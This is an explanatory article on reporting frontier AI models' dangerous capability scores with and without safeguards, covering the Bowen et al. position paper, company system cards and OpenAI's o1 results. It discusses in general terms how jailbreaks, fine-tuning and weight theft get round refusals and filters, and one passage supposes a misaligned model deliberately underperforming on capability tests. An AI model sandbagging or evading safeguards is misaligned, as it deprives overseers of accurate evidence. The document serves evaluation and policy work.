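# Reporting the dangerous capabilities of frontier AI models before and after safeguards

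## What a capability score measures with and without safeguards

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how far an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests before release and publish some of the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. They also train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, so testers can score a model with or without these safeguards. A pre-mitigation result is the score of a version that does not refuse and has no filters, while a post-mitigation result is the score of the version users get, with its refusal training and any filters in place. The two scores can differ widely, and companies vary in which they publish. Whether companies should report both, and whether the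 law should require it, depends first on what each score measures.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. Under this definition, an evaluator has to name the harmful outcome and the actor, and know what expertise, money and equipment that actor already has.

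Capability tests include multiple-choice questions on hazardous science, hacking exercises that the model attempts alone in an isolated network, and trials with people. The result of a trial with people depends heavily on which step of the route to harm it covers. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure.

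The simplest tests give a model a point for each task it completes and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge and refused to share it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Developers base decisions on these scores, so it matters whether a score was measured with or without safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance by the developer, that triggers stronger safeguards or security. If a developer tests the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, the refusals can keep the score below the threshold, and the model then lacks the protection needed for its underlying ability.

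In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models in the chemical and biological domain. They separately measured what each model knew, using multiple-choice questions, how well the service resisted an automated attacker over several turns, and how usable the harmful content was once the model complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models gave answers that were no less usable when they did comply. Jin and colleagues conclude that measuring only knowledge overstates the risk, since a model may know the answer and still refuse, and that measuring only refusal understates it, since the few harmful answers a model gives may be good ones. Their grader was itself a language model and scored answers roughly 18 to 24 points higher, out of 100, than three human experts did, so the rankings deserve more trust than the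 absolute scores.

### Protections inside the weights and outside them

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Some safeguards change the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these safeguards as "baked into the model parameters" and treats them separately from the controls that operate once a model is in use.

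Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard of the first kind. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, often on the basis of human ratings, and this changes the weights so that the model tends to decline them. Developers can also filter the training data, removing documents on topics such as dangerous virology before training begins so that the model never learns what they contain. Unlearning is further training that suppresses knowledge the model has already picked up. Bengio and colleagues warn that current unlearning methods can be fragile and can damage other abilities.

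System-level safeguards operate outside the model and do not change its weights. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models, scan each request and each answer and block those that look dangerous. Monitoring software and human reviewers look for suspicious patterns across an account, and the developer can ban the customer. These safeguards run on machines that the developer or its hosting partner controls.

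A user may not be able to tell which kind of safeguard stopped a request. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) counts an uninformative reply as a refusal whether it results from the model's own training or from a separate classifier. Jin and colleagues separated the two and found that silent drops by the serving layer, where a request gets no reply, ran as high as 78.6%. Counting these drops separately from the models' own refusals changed the models' ranking on expected harm.

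A safeguard stays with a stolen model only if it is built into the weights. Someone who steals the weights does not get the classifiers, and the developer cannot monitor their use or close their account. Refusal training is copied with the weights, but the thief can remove it with further training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make doing so burdensome. Gaps left by filtering the training data are also copied, and they are harder to reverse because the thief has to train the model on material it never learned.

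### Who meets which version

These differences sort the people who might misuse a model into groups, for whom different scores are informative.

| Who | Protections in the weights | Protections outside the weights | Most informative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Active | Active | Post-mitigation |
| Jailbreaker, who words requests so as to get past the safeguards | Active, but open to evasion | Active, but open to evasion; a ban may end the attempt | Somewhere between the two, depending on how well the safeguards hold |
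| Approved customer with lighter safeguards | Active, or a variant that refuses less | Partly off | A separate score for that configuration |
| Thief of the weights | Refusal training removable; missing knowledge stays missing until retraining | None | Pre-mitigation |
| Downloader of an open-weight model | Refusal training removable; missing knowledge stays missing until retraining | Only those the downloader chooses to run | Pre-mitigation, after fine-tuning |

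An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Someone who downloads those weights is in nearly the same technical position as someone who steals a model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but that a user with access to the model can trivially disable them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "trust-based access" as one argument a developer can offer for safety. The argument is that the people who get the model are unlikely to use it for severe harm, and identity checks and special usage policies support that claim. A developer may then relax some filters for a customer such as a vetted laboratory. Neither the score with all safeguards nor the score with none describes the model that laboratory uses.

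Some jailbreakers can alter a model nearly as freely as someone who has stolen its weights, because certain companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service. These services have moderation meant to catch harmful training data, but Bowen and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers easily got past it and restored the unsafe behaviour.

### Two models with the same safeguarded score

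An invented example shows how much one number can hide. Suppose a test consists of 100 hazardous tasks. Model A can solve 70 of them and refuses 85% of requests. Model B can solve 12 and refuses 12.5%. Assume that refusals fall evenly across the tasks, and that a model solves every task within its ability once it agrees to try. The expected score with safeguards is then the number of solvable tasks times the share of requests that get an answer:

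- Model A: 70 × 0.15 = 10.5
- Model B: 12 × 0.875 = 10.5

A system card with only post-mitigation results would give both models the same figure. Without safeguards the figures are 70 and 12.

If a user instead tries every task ten times, and each refusal is independent of the others, the chance that model A refuses a given task all ten times is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. Model A therefore answers about 80% of the requests at least once, and the user gets about 56 solved tasks (0.80 × 70). With model B, ten attempts raise the number of solved tasks only from 10.5 to 12.

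| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards, one try | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| With safeguards, ten tries, independent refusals | about 56 | about 12 |
| Without safeguards | 70 | 12 |

Treating the tries as independent is a simplification, and the true total could be lower or higher. A classifier that blocks a sentence once will probably block it again. In the extreme case, model A always refuses the same 85% of tasks and always answers the rest, so ten identical tries solve no more tasks than one try. But real attackers reword the request, translate it, or break it into harmless-looking pieces, and a method that works on one task may work on the next thirty. That can push the total above 56. Monitoring can lower it. If the developer closes the account after three tries per task, the same arithmetic gives about 27 solved tasks, at least until the attacker opens a new account.

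The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) provides a rough real counterpart to the ten tries. It put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. The figure is for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, so it applies only loosely to people who ask for forbidden help. If the attempts were independent, 50% over ten tries would correspond to only about 7% on each, and a test with a single try per attack would have found that the safeguards held about 93% of the time.

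Bowen and colleagues treat a post-mitigation result as a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do, because testers cannot know every jailbreak that someone will later find. A safeguard robustness test, in which people try to get round the protections, gives a closer estimate of that harm, but it cannot find every jailbreak either.

The pre-mitigation score is also a lower bound, but for a different reason. It depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated tries to bring out the most a model can do. This team got a score of 70 from Model A, and a more patient team might get 80.

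### Where the score without safeguards misleads

Developers often train a model for several goals at once, including refusal, so Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier "pre-mitigation model" may never have existed, although the term implies that safety training comes after the capable model is built and tested. The raw model from the first stage of training is a poor substitute because it follows instructions badly and would fail many tasks for that reason alone. To measure capabilities without safeguards, the developer then has to make a helpful-only model, a variant trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, often purely for testing. OpenAI, which asks for a test version with a negligible rate of safety refusals, also acknowledges that this may require a separate variant.

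A separate variant is a different model from the released one, and it may be weaker because it may get less training and attention. If model A's helpful-only variant could solve only 50 of the 100 tasks, the system card would understate what a thief could do with the released model's weights, and readers would mistake that score for the worst case. Bowen and colleagues require the variant to be at least about as capable as the released model on subjects where neither refuses. A developer can check this by running both on harmless science and coding tasks. In their experiments with the open-weight Llama 3 models, fine-tuning for helpfulness sharply reduced refusals without lowering accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions. This is somewhat reassuring, but multiple-choice questions are not very demanding, and a loss of skill might appear only in long tasks with tools.

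The error can also go in the other direction when a safeguard removes knowledge instead of blocking access to it. Suppose the developer of model A uses unlearning to erase what the model needs for 40 of the 70 tasks it can solve, and assume the erasure holds. If the testers branched off their helpful-only variant before the erasure, it still scores 70, but a thief who takes the released weights gets a model that can solve only 30. If the testers had built the variant from the released weights, it would also have scored 30. A pre-mitigation score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states which safeguards the test version lacked and when in training it split from the product.

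The best evidence on how well such removal holds up comes from filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents that touched on dual-use biology. They then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after the main training. The filtering did not harm their general abilities.

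However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A thief who has the right documents recovers some of the capability that the filter removed, so the true figure for model A's thief would lie somewhere between 30 and 70.

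These models are also small by frontier standards, and it is unclear how filtering affects larger ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering removed more capability from larger models than from smaller ones. Casper and colleagues are more cautious. They write that filtering seems to have lasting effects when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but to work less well on niche topics. They leave open whether larger models need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each document.

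Developers may also have reasons to keep a model that retains the dangerous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions a technique that produces two models, one without the dual-use capability and one that retains it, possibly for trusted users only. A company that keeps an unrestricted version, whether for those users or for its own tests, must protect a second set of weights. Bowen and colleagues consider the danger from break-ins and insiders especially acute at such organisations. If someone steals the unrestricted weights, the higher score is the right measure of the stolen model's capability.

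## The argument for reporting both results, and its test on four models

In March 2025 Dillon Bowen, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy of FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, published a position paper arguing that developers should report dangerous capability results both with and without safeguards. They wrote it mainly for policymakers, who have to set rules on model access, release and security. Bowen and colleagues claim that either result alone can mislead these readers, and support this with a survey of company disclosures up to early 2025 and a small experiment on four commercial models.

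*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary for a wider audience, presents the pre-mitigation result as a way to anticipate the worst case, in which the safeguards have failed. That result doesn't show how likely the safeguards are to fail. A post-mitigation result helps in judging that likelihood but doesn't show how much harm a failure would cause.

### Four combinations of capability and refusal

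Bowen and colleagues combine a measurement of how capable a model is without safeguards with a measurement of how often the released version complies with dangerous requests. Most customers reach a commercial model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model whose weights stay on the developer's machines. Different combinations of the two results support different decisions by the developer about whether to offer that access, whether to release the weights openly, and how closely to guard them.

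| Capability without safeguards | Compliance with dangerous requests | API access | Open release | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Acceptable while the safeguards hold | No | Strict, with protection against fine-tuning attacks |
| High | High | Only after the developer strengthens the safeguards | No | Strict |
| Low | Low | Acceptable | Possibly acceptable | Less critical |
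| Low | High | Acceptable for now, but the safeguards may not do for a stronger model | Possibly acceptable | Less critical |

Only the decision on API access depends on compliance. The other two decisions depend on capability, because fine-tuning can undo refusals. A company that publishes only a post-mitigation score therefore tells readers very little about those two.

Bowen and colleagues worry about a model that complies with every dangerous request, even if it has no dangerous capabilities, because its successor might have them. If a company tests its safeguards only once a model is capable enough to need them, it may discover their weaknesses when a failure can already do serious harm.

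The standard for calling a capability "low" also has to be stricter for an open release than for an API, because a developer can withdraw a model from its API but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The capability would have to stay low after fine-tuning and with any tools people later attach to the model.

### What companies had published by early 2025

In the survey, only OpenAI's o1 had both pre- and post-mitigation results. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, without clearly defining the term, and had published no post-mitigation evaluations. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave only post-mitigation results, with little detail on methods. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 had one sentence, which said that Meta had not detected a meaningful uplift for malicious actors. (Uplift is how much more people can do with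 a model than without it.) Alibaba published only basic post-mitigation evaluations of Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

The survey's judgment of some developers was too harsh. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a trial in which people answered harmful biological questions using internet search alone, the model without safeguards or the model with them. People using the model without safeguards answered faster and, Anthropic believed, slightly more accurately. Those using the model with safeguards showed no change in speed or accuracy. Anthropic had therefore reported a post-mitigation result, although it gave no figures for either group. The trial also supports the position paper's argument better than most of the survey does, because it shows the same test giving different results for the two versions. Someone who saw only the result with safeguards would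 have concluded that the model made no difference.

The phrase "low-refusal version" doesn't quite fit Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the company measured refusals across topics and found that they substantially reduced the model's usefulness for clearly harmful queries. It then used unspecified "internal research techniques" to get answers without refusals and estimate how a helpful-only model would have performed. Anthropic acknowledged that this could underestimate the capability of a real helpful-only model, since safety training may cause a model to hedge its answers on worrying topics even when it replies. The addendum touches on the model both before and after safeguards, but it too gives no dangerous capability scores to compare.

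OpenAI had also run a comparison before o1. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a biological test in which OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version specially trained not to refuse. The questions covered every main stage of creating a biological threat, from the idea to release. Google may also have had more information than it published. A forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Google DeepMind as saying it gave outside testers the ability to "turn down or turn off safety filters".

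Meta did much more testing than its one sentence suggests. In the trial that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports, teams of two spent six hours writing plans for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a collection of hundreds of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans on four stages of an attack, and Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models separately. But Meta does not state whether the models refused any requests during the trial. If they did, the lack of uplift could partly reflect refusals that anyone who downloads Llama 3 can remove.

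DeepSeek later published a safety report as part of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with results both with and without the external risk control system used in the company's official service. The comparison is useful to people who run the model themselves, but the model still has its refusal training when the external system is off. The tests also measure how safely the model behaves, so they do not give a pre-mitigation capability score.

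### The experiment with o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro

To show how their four combinations would work, Bowen and colleagues tested o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions of these models, so they used scores on WMDP-Chem as a stand-in for capability without safeguards. WMDP-Chem is a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. The questions are harmless enough that they should not normally trigger refusals or filters, even in a model that would refuse to help build a weapon.

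To measure compliance, they rewrote WMDP-Chem questions as 39 open requests of the kind an adversary might make when trying to build a chemical weapon, and recorded how often each model complied. They counted a model as highly capable if its accuracy was above 60%, and as insufficiently safeguarded if its compliance was above 20%.

The table gives their results and the decisions that follow with an accuracy limit of 60% or 80%, keeping the compliance limit at 20%.

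| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Decision with a 60% limit | Decision with an 80% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | API access only, with secure weights | Wider access possible |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% | Stronger safeguards needed | Acceptable for now, with weak safeguards |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Wider access possible | Wider access possible |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Wider access possible | Wider access possible |

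Raising the limit from 60% to 80% changes the verdict on both OpenAI models, although their scores stay the same. GPT-4o goes from a serious concern to an acceptable product, and o1 from a model whose weights need protection to a candidate for open release. Lowering the limit to 50% would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the same group as o1. Bowen and colleagues call both limits "arbitrary" and describe the exercise as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

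A defensible limit would need some connection to harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out criteria for deciding when help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons has crossed a threshold. It compares the model's help with what people could already achieve using search engines, published literature and forums. Participants' relevant education or experience must fall within a set range, and the scenarios must involve attacks intended to cause 100 or more casualties. A multiple-choice score does not meet any of these criteria.

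### How much the experiment can support

The main difference between GPT-4o and the other models is probably real. On 39 requests, 50% compliance means about 20 compliant answers. Treating the requests as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 66%, well above the 20% limit.

The results for the other models are less clear. Six compliant answers out of 39, or about 15%, give an interval of roughly 7% to 30%, while four out of 39, or about 10%, give roughly 4% to 24%. Both intervals include the 20% limit, so the experiment can't establish that o1 or the other two models comply less often than that, even on requests like these. It also can't show how they would respond to a patient attacker who rewords each request.

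The capability scores come from a larger sample but are a weaker measure. With about 400 questions, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55% is barely distinguishable from the 60% limit. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 45% means it knows about 27% of the answers, and a score of 75% means it knows about 67%. The models may therefore differ more in knowledge than in raw score.

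The bigger problem is that a model's knowledge on multiple-choice tests is weak evidence of how much practical help it can give. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes this point for biology, where access to knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants. The researchers chose models with strong scores on three biology benchmarks and provided them without safety classifiers, but still found no significant benefit.

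Using the released model as a stand-in for a helpful-only one is easier to defend, since the paper's Llama 3 experiment suggests refusal training barely affects multiple-choice scores. But the released model cannot replace a helpful-only one in tasks such as planning a synthesis, where it would refuse or give cautious answers.

The experiment is therefore better evidence for reporting both results than for any verdict on a particular model. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same accuracy, but GPT-4o complied three to five times as often. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance, but their accuracy differed by at least 25 points. Someone with only one measurement would have missed one of these differences.

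### Whether one safety case is enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a stated setting. Critics of reporting both results can argue that a developer needs only one sound safety case. If a model can't help with a chemical attack even without safeguards, it doesn't matter whether it refuses to. Attackers also can't get a model's dangerous knowledge if its safeguards reliably stop them and nobody can steal the weights. Good tests take time and scarce experts, which the developer could better use elsewhere once either argument is sound.

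Anthropic's policy partly follows this reasoning. Anthropic applies stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when it has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. It can therefore protect a model as though it had reached the threshold without first settling exactly how capable it is. In its report on deployment under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections, Anthropic argues that its safeguards against CBRN misuse are robust to persistent attempts to bypass them.

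Bowen and colleagues answer both versions of the argument. A model may be safe because its capabilities are low, but without testing its safeguards, the company will not know whether they would be good enough for a more advanced model. A pre-mitigation test is needed even when strong safeguards may prevent misuse today, because without it nobody can judge how much risk would arise if they failed.

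The point about future models is the weaker part of this answer. If a model is far below any worrying level of capability, even after serious elicitation, the pre-mitigation result alone can justify its release. The company can test the next model's safeguards when it builds that model. Testing early would be prudent, but not doing so doesn't make the current release unsafe.

Their answer succeeds against a case based only on a post-mitigation result. Every safeguard sometimes fails, and how many failures are tolerable depends on what gets through. One successful jailbreak in a thousand attempts may be acceptable if it yields only textbook material, but not if it lets the model guide a novice through making a weapon. The developer also needs to know the capability to decide how much to spend on protecting the weights. Knowing it matters more as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski,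 Bowen and colleagues, found that the difference in dangerous capabilities between safeguarded models and modified ones widened with scale.

Anthropic's approach avoids part of this problem by assuming that the model has reached one threshold. But if there is a higher threshold that requires stricter protections, the company still has to show that the model has not reached it, so it eventually needs a capability result.

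### Lower bounds, theft and misaligned models

Critics can also object that a capability score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic suspected that its own testers had missed something with Claude 3 Opus, which did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* infers that the UK's AI Safety Institute had only very shallow access to that model, and warns that users with more time and better techniques might later find capabilities that an evaluator with such access had missed. A low published score could then give policymakers false confidence.

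This is a good reason to distrust low scores, but not to withhold them. A high score still shows that the model has a dangerous capability, even if the testers missed some of what it can do. Developers can allow for weak elicitation by acting well before scores reach the level they consider dangerous. For Claude 3, Anthropic deliberately set a relatively low threshold for closer review by experts, such as an increase of more than 25% in the accuracy of people with less than expert knowledge, compared with using Google alone. Reporting the post-mitigation score instead of the pre-mitigation one wouldn't solve the problem, because it is also only a lower bound, and usually a lower one.

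Making a helpful-only model for testing creates a different danger, because it gives thieves and insiders a new target. An insider with a few hours of access might get dangerous help from the model without knowing how to fine-tune it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* makes the related argument that a model can be a threat before any customer can use it, although it supports continuing capability tests before release.

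The usual reply is that a competent thief could turn the released model into something much like the helpful-only copy. This is largely true if refusal training is the only protection in the weights, and the copy then adds little to what the thief could gain. But the evaluation creates a real additional risk if an insider can query the test model but cannot copy any weights, or if the developer has removed dangerous knowledge from the released model but not from the test version.

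Developers can reduce that risk by limiting access to the test model, guarding it at least as well as the released model's weights, and deleting it after testing. They can also avoid creating a separate variant, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by getting non-refusing answers in other ways, but they may then underestimate the model's capabilities. The risk of theft is therefore a strong objection to careless testing, but not a sufficient reason to forgo all pre-mitigation testing.

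The argument is harder to apply to misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Both kinds of result mainly concern people who ask a model for help in causing harm, but a misaligned model might cause harm without being asked. It could refuse every dangerous question in an evaluation and still misuse its access to a computer network later. It might also deliberately do badly in capability tests, which would make even the pre-mitigation score misleading.

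Capability results are still of some use in judging misalignment, because a model that lacks a skill cannot use it for its own ends. Anthropic tested a lower-refusal version of Claude 3 Opus on five tasks, including exploiting a vulnerable service to steal user keys and writing a simple self-spreading program. The model failed at least three, which kept it below the company's warning level. If it was really trying, this is evidence of what it could do alone as well as for a criminal. Refusal rates are almost no help in judging misalignment. Reporting both results can make misuse easier to judge, but the objection largely holds for misalignment, which developers need other tests to assess.

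### What companies should disclose, and to whom

Bowen and colleagues end their position paper by recommending that the law require companies to disclose pre- and post-mitigation capabilities to approved government bodies. They also recommend standardised evaluation methods and minimum transparency requirements for what companies tell the public.

Disclosing the full results confidentially to government would let officials examine them without publishing details that could help an attacker. It would also give the public some assurance when a company withholds information. Anthropic, for instance, keeps an unredacted internal version of its report on AI Safety Level 3 deployment, with proprietary information and material that could help threat actors. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later reporting standard, similarly lets developers leave sensitive details out of a public report if they confirm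 that they shared them with an independent party, which then provides an attestation. In their July summary, Bowen and colleagues go further and recommend giving government institutes access to the pre-mitigation models themselves, under strict security protocols. Officials could then check a company's results instead of only reading them, but this would extend access to a dangerous model beyond the company.

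The survey shows why common methods matter. Readers cannot compare two "low-refusal" models if neither developer explains how often its model still refused, and a trial like Meta's is hard to interpret if they don't know which version of the model people used. Bowen and colleagues also want companies to assess how well safeguards withstand adversarial attacks, which they could not do with their own 39 requests.

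They want companies to tell the public at least whether a model exceeds dangerous capability thresholds that the company set in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5. They also ask companies to consider publishing the raw scores, as OpenAI did for o1. A separate critique, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, calls for better elicitation and asks companies to explain what would change their minds. Readers can do little to check a company's reasoning from a statement about a threshold alone. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 produced a "minor uplift" without safeguards and stayed below its limit of a 25% increase in accuracy, but readers could not tell whether the increase was 2% or 24%.

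## OpenAI: from two published risk scores to one capability test

In the survey by Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 was the only model with published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI's rules at the time called for two risk ratings of every model. Four months after publishing the o1 results, OpenAI replaced those rules. The new rules call for one capability test, on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and a separate assessment of the safeguards.

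### Two ratings for different decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to acquire resources or copy itself. OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For CBRN weapons, for example, a model rated medium helps experts create a known threat, while one rated high gives meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field.

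OpenAI planned to give each model a pre-mitigation and a post-mitigation rating in every category, on a scorecard it would keep updating. It would base both ratings on the same evaluations, run on different versions of the model. The pre-mitigation tests would use raw models with tailored prompts, and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. The post-mitigation tests would use the model with its safeguards in place. In both sets of tests, testers would look for the worst case.

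| Decision | Rating it depended on | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model | Post-mitigation | Medium or below |
| Developing it further | Post-mitigation | High or below |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Pre-mitigation | Stronger security once the rating reaches high, or OpenAI forecasts that it will |

This split makes sense because customers get the model with its safeguards, while a thief can remove them. If OpenAI had tied security to the post-mitigation rating, better refusals could have led it to guard the weights less closely, even though the weights would have been just as useful to a thief.

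The rule on further development is less obvious, since a model still in training has no customers. OpenAI also counted containment measures as mitigations, such as restricting access to a few named employees. A model rated critical before mitigations could therefore be rated high after them, partly because so few people could use it. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not start critical-level tasks on its own.

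This broad idea of a mitigation fits badly with the plan to run the same tests twice. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted customers might be an effective mitigation. But that restriction, like an account ban, changes only who can use the model, so a second run of the test would give the same score.

### The paired results for o1

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) compares the near-final product with a research-only version that had different post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, and lacked the additional safety training. The card describes OpenAI's classifiers, monitoring and account suspensions separately, so the paired scores mainly show the effect of training, and probably little of the effect of system-level safeguards.

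OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results, rated the pre-mitigation model medium for persuasion and CBRN, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. It gave the post-mitigation model the same ratings "to err on the side of caution". These ratings did not prevent OpenAI from selling the model, because a model rated medium could still go on sale.

The *o3-mini System Card* reports that the advisory group recommended classifying the pre-mitigation version of the next model as medium overall, so it too was within the release limit before any safeguards. OpenAI never had to apply the scheme to the case it was built for, a model rated high without safeguards that had to be brought down to medium. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards.

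The individual test scores were more informative than the ratings. The table lists scores for the tests where OpenAI gave figures for both versions of o1, or a difference from which they can be calculated.

| Test of o1 | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding the error in a laboratory procedure, 108 open questions | 6 points above GPT-4o | 8 points above GPT-4o |
| BioLP-Bench: similar questions with short answers | 33–34% | 33–34% |
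| Finding a published virus genome online | 83% | 83% |
| Ordering synthetic DNA online | 0% | 0% |
| MakeMePay: share of conversations in which the model, playing a con artist, gets a payment from GPT-4o | 24% | 27% |
| MakeMePay: share of the available money it gets | 5% | 4% |
| MLE-bench: share of 75 machine-learning contests with at least a bronze medal, given ten attempts | 27% | 24% |

Safety training made almost no difference to these scores. That is unsurprising for the laboratory questions, which are about repairing procedures and don't openly ask for a weapon. Safety training also made no difference to the earlier o1-preview's score in software engineering, a skill OpenAI tested as part of autonomy. Both versions of the model solved 41.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

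The versions differed much more when the requests were openly dangerous, but OpenAI often had no post-mitigation score to report for those requests. In one test, 46 biology experts compared the models' answers to long questions about biological threats with some of the best answers from human experts. They preferred pre-mitigation o1's answers 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% for ease of execution in a laboratory. OpenAI did not show total scores for the post-mitigation models because those models consistently refused at certain stages. It left post-mitigation o1 out of a test of political persuasion for the same reason.

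The radiological and nuclear tests offer a clearer comparison. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with a pre-mitigation model, trying to get help with a weapon. After review, 32 conversations were rated low and 10 medium. Post-mitigation o1 refused every prompt that had been rated medium or high, and OpenAI rated it low for this kind of weapon. This shows that safety training had an effect, though only on prompts written for another model. A specialist with time to work around the refusals might have gotten more help.

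For cybersecurity, OpenAI's discussion of the results gives figures only for the post-mitigation o1 model. With 12 attempts at each task, it solved 46% of hacking challenges at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level. o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%, and OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview following instructions better. Without a pre-mitigation figure, readers can't check whether refusals also lowered o1's scores.

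In a chart of autonomy tasks, such as renting a graphics processor online, OpenAI plotted only the higher of the two o1 results, "for ease of visualization". That is a reasonable way to estimate the most o1 could do, but it keeps readers from comparing the two versions.

### When the model with safeguards scored higher

With its safety training, o1 did two points better on ProtocolQA and three points better on the number of payments in MakeMePay than without it, but neither gap is strong evidence of a real difference. The ProtocolQA gap is about two questions out of 108. OpenAI ran 1,000 MakeMePay conversations per comparison, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is almost four points, and a three-point gap could easily be chance.

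The post-mitigation version of o1-preview found the virus genome in all of its roughly ten attempts, while the pre-mitigation version found it in none of its roughly ten. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Safety training is also an unlikely cause, because it does not teach a model to search a genome archive. The cause is probably the rest of the post-training, which also differed between the versions and may have made the released one better at using tools or completing tasks.

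The test version of o1-preview was therefore probably the weaker assistant. When a safeguarded version scores higher by more than chance would explain, its score is the better estimate of what a thief could achieve.

The pre-mitigation version of o1 may also have still refused some requests. OpenAI gave both versions a standard set of harmful requests in 12 categories and measured how often their replies were not unsafe. The pre-mitigation version scored between 96% and 100%, depending on the category, and the released version between 98% and 100%. On requests about violent wrongdoing, the pre-mitigation version scored 98% and the released version 100%. A reply can be safe without being a refusal, and the pre-mitigation version did answer biological questions that the released one declined. But it evidently did not comply with everything, even without the additional safety training, so some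 of its capability scores may still include refusals.

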